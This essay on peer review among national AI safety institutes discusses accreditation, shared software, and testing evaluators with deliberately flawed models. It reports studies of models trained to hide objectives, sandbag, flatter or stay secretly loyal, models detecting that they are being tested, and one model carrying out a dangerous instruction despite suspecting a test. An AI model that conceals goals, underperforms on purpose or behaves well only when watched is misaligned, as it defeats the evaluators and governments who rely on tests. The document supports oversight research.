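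Recognition also requires knowing when an old result still applies. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that teams sharing test facilities should be able to reuse evidence that the safety controls work, and check only what differs in their own tests. It leaves methods for deciding when that evidence still applies to future research. Institutes would face the same difficulty if, for example, Japan wanted to use a British result after the developer had updated the model.

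*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an accreditation programme for private auditors of AI companies and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the US inspector of accounting firms. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access.

Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards could turn audits into box-ticking and that loose ones would let companies shop for lenient auditors. Standards can also take years to change, while AI can change greatly within months. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the new body's board members, and giving many seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries, so that no one government or industry controls it. The PCAOB lacks the first protection, so a single US agency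 could replace almost its entire board.

This plan would cover private auditors, but governments might be less willing to let an outside body discipline their own institutes. Mutual review would be easier for them to accept because it would not put any institute under a higher authority.

### No agreed standard for an institute

Reviewers would need a standard to judge an institute against. Accreditation bodies have one, ISO/IEC 17011, but AI safety institutes have no equivalent. The closest documents cover individual evaluations. For example, AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. An institute could meet these conditions in one evaluation and still be unable to carry out another.

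Adan and colleagues ask more broadly who controls test design, computers and access to models, and whether an evaluator can publish and continue its work without anyone else's approval. They had to answer from public documents, so they could not tell whether Canada's institute had chosen not to run models in the joint exercises or had been unable to. Peer reviewers could find out by visiting the institute.

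Existing accreditation would help only a little. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on whether their national accreditation body has signed an ILAC or IAF arrangement. But a signature does not show that the body's assessors could recognise a poor test of an AI model.

Even a better standard would not show whether an institute's verdicts were right. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a system was safe. If an institute reports that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, reviewers can check how it reached its conclusion, but they seldom have a correct answer to compare the conclusion with.

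### Models with planted flaws

Researchers can test evaluators against a known answer by training a model to have a hidden flaw and asking the evaluators to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in its reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective.

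Other teams, who did not know the objective, then examined the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data. Several found the objective, but the team without access to the training data failed. An institute can therefore score badly in such a test because it lacks access, not skill. Reviewers who want to measure skill would have to give every institute the same access, while those who want to know how well an institute protects the public should give it only the access that developers normally allow.

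In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a much larger set of samples: 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The models were also trained not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model and could make ten guesses about what the behaviour was. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

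The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour. With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations. An organiser who planted behaviours only through documents could make a weak institute look good.

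Staff of the British institute have already taken a test of this kind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint exercise by the institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which evaluators had to identify which models were hiding their abilities. They classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five with more access.

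Five models are too few to grade an institute. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least four of five right about 19% of the time, but at least 16 of 20 right only about 0.6% of the time. Institutes could run the test like a laboratory proficiency test, with an outside organiser preparing the models.

### How institutes could be wrong together

Planted flaws would be especially useful because the institutes have several reasons to make the same mistakes. One is shared software. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) lists evaluation software among what the British and American institutes should share by default. The main example is Inspect, the British platform, which could help newer institutes start testing sooner. But if every institute used Inspect, a fault in it could affect all their results. In the network's pilot exercise, institutes found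 errors because their set-ups differed. Thurnherr also warns that too much sharing could lead to a research "monoculture".

The institutes also depend on the same few developers for access to unreleased models. If a developer gave them all a version with some abilities switched off, they could all underestimate the model. Developers can also punish an institute without giving a reason. Thurnherr notes that where the law does not compel companies to share information, they may withhold it from an institute they no longer trust. A reviewer may hesitate to criticise a colleague at another institute for being too close to a developer whose cooperation the reviewer's own institute needs.

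A newer problem is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

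The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (November 2026) studied models that control robots, using dangerous tasks in which researchers could read the model's reasoning. Judging by this reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single answer and 6% when they controlled a robot step by step. One Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the cases in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the study found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the right behaviour might be to refuse, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

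According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model's outputs so often stated that it was being tested.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, ten institutes could test it separately and all reach the same wrong conclusion. Their agreement would look like strong evidence of safety. One advantage of common software is that the method used by Li and colleagues works with any test that runs on Inspect, so institutes could use it to check how easily models recognise each of their tests.

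### Counting independent institutes

Preparata and colleagues showed that mutual tests are guaranteed to identify every faulty member only if most members are sound. The network has ten members, so the guarantee requires that no more than four be faulty. But a member that cannot run models can hardly check another's tests, and members that rely on the same software may fail together. The table applies the majority rule to the roles that Adan and colleagues recorded in the three joint exercises.

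| What counts as an independent reviewer | Number | Most faulty reviewers the group could always identify |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | 10 | 4 |
| A member that ran models in at least one exercise | 8 | 3 |
| A member that ran models in at least two exercises | 3 | 1 |
| A software platform used in the pilot | 2 | 0 |

The last row is a worst case, since two institutes can write very different tests on the same platform. The other rows are optimistic, because the rule assumes that a sound reviewer always notices a fault. Judging by the score in Taylor and colleagues' exercise, competent evaluators would often miss one.

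Time would be a smaller obstacle. If up to three of the eight institutes in the second row were faulty, every institute would need three reviewers, for a total of 24 reviews. The institutes could arrange these without any two reviewing each other. If they spread the work over four years and each review took 66 person-days, the average for a European accreditation evaluation, the total would be about 400 person-days a year, or 50 for each institute.

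### A possible scheme

The scheme below is hypothetical. It combines parts of existing proposals with rules from other professions, and nobody appears to have proposed it as a whole.

| Question | Possible rule | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers? | A panel draws three institutes by lot, excludes direct swaps and adds an expert from outside the network | Models of mutual testing support three reviewers and no swaps; the lottery and the outside expert are inferences |
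| What do they compare the work with? | A written standard, a past test that another institute repeats, and models with planted flaws | Brundage and colleagues suggest repeating audits, and Sheshadri and colleagues supply sample models; using them to judge institutes is an inference |
| Who sees the result? | The public sees a summary and the test scores, and member governments see the full report | Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits of companies |
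| What happens after a bad result? | Other members stop relying on the institute's results in that field until it passes a new test | Measurement institutes lose published claims in this way; applying the rule to AI is an inference |

Suppose South Korea's institute passed the written part of the review but missed most of the planted flaws in a test of hacking abilities. Other members would stop relying on its test results on hacking but could still use its work on Korean-language safeguards. A narrow penalty like this would be easier to impose than expulsion from the network.

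The penalty would have little force now, however, because members do not formally rely on one another's results and so have little to lose. They would need to introduce mutual recognition and mutual review together. Developers could then add some pressure too, since a test by an approved institute might save them from repeating the test in several countries.

Agreeing on the written standard would also take time, and it could soon be out of date. The planted-flaw test could start earlier because institutes would need to agree only on the sample models and the access each institute receives. The organiser would have to make new models for every round, since institutes might otherwise learn to recognise the old ones.

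### Unequal members, secret tests and national champions

Several members are not ready to be full reviewers. Australia ran models in two of the joint exercises, but its institute was still being set up when it agreed to share information with Britain in May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests several tiers of membership, with established institutes at the core. If only core members reviewed others, the reviewers would be more competent, but countries outside the core might see them as superiors, as many countries see FATF.

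Adan and colleagues would rather strengthen the weaker members. They recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. This would cost more than letting Singapore or Britain run the whole exercise, but it would add reviewers who can find errors independently.

Secrecy restricts review most for the most dangerous abilities. Thurnherr advises Britain and the US not to share pre-release test results with the whole network until the model is out. A leak could help competitors or criminals, and detailed test methods can show people how to bring out a dangerous ability. The US also began a classified benchmarking process in June 2026, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Foreign reviewers are unlikely to see those tests.

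Models with planted flaws could get around part of this obstacle. An institute could run its secret tests on these models in its own building and tell the organiser only which ones it considered dangerous. The organiser could then score the verdicts without learning how the tests worked. This would show whether the secret tests could detect a known danger, though not whether the institute reported honestly on real models.

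Some important countries are outside the network. CEPA reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since the network began. China's institute would be a valuable reviewer because it has different political interests and probably works with different developers, so it is less likely to share the errors of the British and American institutes. But they would be reluctant to show it their work for the same reasons.

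Governments also want their own AI companies to succeed. A government whose companies lead the market might welcome a lenient institute at home and dismiss foreign criticism of it as an attack by competitors. Peer reviewers could report that a ministry had suppressed a finding, but they could not force the ministry to publish it. A government can also act against another country's institute, as the White House did when it briefly interrupted British testing in 2026, and choosing reviewers by lottery would not prevent that.

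### Whether weak review would be better than none

Even a review without penalties could find ordinary mistakes. In the pilot exercise, comparison led Singapore's institute to correct a wrong score, although nobody could have forced it to. A review could also catch mistakes in tests that an institute normally runs alone. It would leave a public record as well. Such a record showed in 2016 that Japan had ignored its reviewers' 2007 advice on nuclear inspections.

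Starting early would also give institutes time to train reviewers and learn which questions are useful before governments depend on the answers. This may be the best argument for a weak system, because a government that had to decide quickly about a dangerous model would have no time to create a stronger review system.

The main objection is that a favourable review can do harm, as the 2007 verdict that Japan's nuclear regulator was independent may have done. A good review might help an AI institute persuade a government to release a model the institute had tested badly. Reviewers could reduce this danger by publishing the institute's planted-flaw scores and a list of everything they were not allowed to examine, and by withholding any overall pass until the institute had shown it could find flaws it had not been told about.
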